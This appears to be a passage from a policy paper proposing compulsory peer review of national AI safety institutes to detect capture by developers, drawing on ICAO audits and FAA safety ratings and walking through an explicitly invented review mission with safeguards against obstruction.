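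ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains the scoring. Auditors work through a standard list, which had 790 questions in the 2020 edition, and mark each answer satisfactory or not:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

The average score at the end of 2024 was 78.3% for basic aviation law but only 57.1% for resolving safety problems, so aviation has the same gap between law and practice as money-laundering control. After repeat audits, countries' scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that audits improve oversight, though some authorities may also have learned how to prepare for the questions.

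A few of the requirements concern capture, such as the rule that states must give their safety staff guidance on avoiding conflicts of interest. But an authority can have excellent guidance and still let an inspector overlook faults at a favoured airline. A percentage score can also hide the most important failure. An AI institute that let developers rewrite its conclusions could still satisfy 38 of 40 questions and score 95%.

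ICAO's powers to obtain information would be more useful. It can send a state a mandatory information request and record a late or incomplete answer as a finding. It also tells all member states when a country's oversight is weak enough to create an immediate safety risk. Japan's nuclear regulator ignored several requests from a parliamentary commission, and under a rule like ICAO's its silence would have counted against it. States can still delay. ICAO postponed ten activities at their request between 2022 and 2024, although it had tried to discourage postponements.

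### American ratings and the downgrade of Costa Rica

ICAO leaves it to individual countries to restrict flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself assesses foreign authorities against ICAO's standards, and puts each country in Category 1 if it complies or Category 2 if it does not. The foreign authority sees the findings before the rating is final and can show what it has corrected, and both sides sign a record of their discussions. Under a policy change described in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA also freezes a country's air services to the United States at their current level as soon as it notifies the foreign authority of a concern that calls for reassessment.

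Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996. The FAA reassessed it in October 2018, discussed the results with its aviation authority in February 2019 and announced a downgrade that May, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating* (2019). Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not start new ones. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists the country in Category 1 again.

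The penalty fell on airlines, which gave them a reason to want a better regulator. That may have helped Costa Rica recover, though the ratings alone do not prove it. Category 2 can mean that a country lacks the necessary laws, or that its authority is short of expertise, trained staff, proper records or inspection procedures, so the downgrade was not a finding of capture.

The FAA found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed, and by 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1. The FAA presents this as evidence that the programme works. The comparison makes the programme look somewhat better than it is, because the FAA removes inactive countries from the list, and a country whose airlines fly to the United States has more reason than most to meet the standard.

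*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) discusses aviation and shipping audits but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. One obstacle, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge, is that the major powers' interests are much closer in aviation than in AI. Another is that most countries that might penalise the United States over its AI testing need American models. In aviation the dependence ran the other way, because Costa Rica's airlines needed American airports.

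### Three designs compared

| | Invited mutual learning | Compulsory review with published grades | Review tied to market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would join | Most of the Network's members, perhaps including the United States | Members willing to be graded, with the United States doubtful | Countries with large markets, above all the EU, which could rate others without their consent |
| What it could detect | Poor methods, and differences in how institutes read the same result | Restrictive access agreements, conflicts of interest and unexplained changes to reports | The same if the host opens its files, otherwise only what is public |
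| What would follow a bad finding | Private advice, and another visit if the host wants one | Publication, a lower membership status and a follow-up visit | Foreign governments reject the institute's test results or restrict new models |

A mutual-learning scheme could grow out of work that institutes already do together. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AISI and the EU AI Office run joint tests, recognise each other's results, and sometimes interpret the same results separately where methods are uncertain. The proposal is meant to improve testing, but separate interpretation might also reveal leniency. If one institute kept rating its home developers' models as safer than a foreign institute did from the same logs, the difference would need explaining.

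Joint tests are weaker evidence of independence than they may seem. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that this does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. A captured institute could do good work on a joint test but soften only its own reports. It could also avoid review by never inviting reviewers.

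To make review compulsory, the Network would have to require it for membership and adopt a standard such as the eight requirements drafted earlier. Reviewers could not force a government to act, but publishing their findings would oblige it to explain itself. *Who Can Say No?* cites a Swedish precedent, in which senior judges state publicly, before parliament votes, whether a proposed law is sound, but cannot stop it. To guard against empty reassurance, the independent body proposed in the paper would dissolve after two years if no laboratory or fund had taken part. A review of AI institutes could have a similar clause, ending it if no country with a frontier developer had accepted a visit.

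A bad grade would have the most force if it affected market access. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) expects that institutes would need to recognise one another's results under an international agreement, and the mildest penalty would be withdrawing that recognition. A government could go further and copy the treatment of Costa Rica, leaving existing models on sale but making new ones wait until another institute had tested them. A full import ban would seriously harm the country imposing it.

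Developers facing a trade penalty might press their government to discredit the reviewers instead of improving the institute. The host would also have more reason to guard its files. Compulsory review with published grades therefore looks like the best design for exposing capture. A host could not avoid it by staying silent, and would have less to lose from being open than under a trade penalty. Trade penalties would be easier to justify once reviewers had shown that they could tell a captured institute from a poorly funded one.

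### One mission from request to follow-up

This mission is an illustration of the compulsory design, and the host, the developer and the figures are invented.

In January the Network's secretariat asks the host for a review, as it does with every member every two years, and then picks six reviewers. The chair once ran a national audit office. Two members have tested AI models, one is a former bank examiner used to reading case files, one is a lawyer, and one comes from a campaign group. None comes from the host country or a country the host will soon review. None has worked in the past two years for a developer whose models the host tests, and none holds shares in one. They agree not to take a job with such a developer for a year after the review.

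The rule about later jobs matters because people in this field change jobs quickly. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though that is not evidence of bias in the report.

Finding the two specialists would be the hardest part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that non-profits and government-backed institutes probably employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier safety evaluation. Private evaluators could not easily fill the gap, because many depend on developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that outside evaluation relies on companies' goodwill, which exposes it to capture too. However, most of this mission is reading records, which auditors from other fields can do.

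In February the team requests two years of documents and gives the host six weeks to supply:

- a list of all tests, including abandoned ones, with the original plans
- access agreements and side letters
- every dated draft of every report
- correspondence with developers and other government offices about tests and reports
- staff employment histories, financial declarations and internal complaints

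The visit lasts two weeks and ends on 15 May. The team chooses 15 current and eight former staff members from personnel records and interviews them without managers present. The host has released former staff in writing from any confidentiality duty that would stop them answering. Reviewers with security clearances handle the classified files.

The team then compares first drafts with final reports. The drafts contain 48 severity ratings for the home developer's models and 40 for foreign ones. After developers commented, 12 of the 48 home ratings (25%) became milder, compared with only 3 of the 40 foreign ratings (7.5%). The home developer might have spotted more errors, so the team reads the reason for each change. All three changes for foreign models followed a repeat test or a documented correction, as did seven of the 12 for the home developer. The other five have no recorded reason,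 and two former testers separately say that a manager told them to avoid "surprises" before a product launch.

On 15 June the host receives the draft report and has 20 working days to reply. It produces a log showing that a repeat test justified one of the five changes, and the team removes that case from its findings. The host disputes the other four but offers no evidence. It can publish its objections alongside the report but cannot change the grade.

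The report must appear by 13 August, 90 days after the visit, whether or not the host agrees. It states that the institute softened four ratings without recording a reason and fails the requirement on developers' comments. It does not claim to prove that the developer intended this. A year later, a smaller team with at least two new members examines a random sample of the reports completed since.

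A captured institute could interfere at every stage.

| Step | How it could block or mislead the reviewers | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Delay the visit until an awkward witness has left | One postponement of up to three months, announced publicly |
| Choice of team | Accuse a known critic of a conflict of interest | The host must give evidence, and the secretariat decides |
| Documents | Omit an abandoned test, or discuss changes only by telephone | Check the list against logs of access to models, and treat missing records as a finding |
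| Interviews | Coach staff, or hint that candour will harm their careers | Include former staff and name no sources |
| Comparison of drafts | Make the first draft mild, so that nobody needs to soften it | A specialist rates a sample again from the original test logs |
| Right of reply | Send hundreds of trivial corrections | One reply, limited to errors that the host can document |
| Publication | Declare the findings classified | Publish the number of unexplained changes, which the host has agreed in advance not to withhold |
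| Follow-up | Tidy the paperwork in the cases already criticised | Choose new cases at random |

### Objections

Peer review can suit AI institutes even though most of them do not regulate. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* says they "will only guide regulation, not make it". ICAO audits accident investigators as well as regulators, although investigators establish what went wrong and do not license airlines. It checks whether they control the evidence and are free from outside instructions, and found that only 44% of states have set up an independent investigation authority. ICAO does this because a lack of independence can weaken the credibility of an investigator's conclusions. The same applies to an AI institute, which has little influence except through its findings.

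The objection is partly valid for access to models. Reviewers should attribute an institute's lack of legal powers to the government and grade the institute on what it controls.

Another difficulty is that reviews can go out of date quickly. The FAA considers its assessments unreliable after two years without regular safety contact with the foreign authority, and AI institutes change faster than aviation authorities. The American centre, for example, had at least three heads in 2026. A review examines how an institute handles drafts, agreements and conflicts of interest, so new models do not make it obsolete, but a new director could change all of these within weeks. The Network could therefore copy ICAO's practice of collecting information between audits. Members would report their figures on changed ratings every year, and the dismissal of an institute's head would trigger an early visit.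 With ten members, each visited every two years, the Network would need five missions a year and ten places for specialists, which seems manageable even with so few qualified people.

Review might also damage trust between testers, who now exchange methods and warnings informally. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. They might withhold more if a colleague who receives a half-finished method could be reviewing them next year. The Network could reduce this risk by drawing most reviewers from outside the institutes and barring them from using anything shared in technical meetings. Testers would probably still be less candid, since participants in the UN's reviews associated openness with less mutual learning. But institutes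 that plan to accept one another's test results need to know whether a partner softens its reports.
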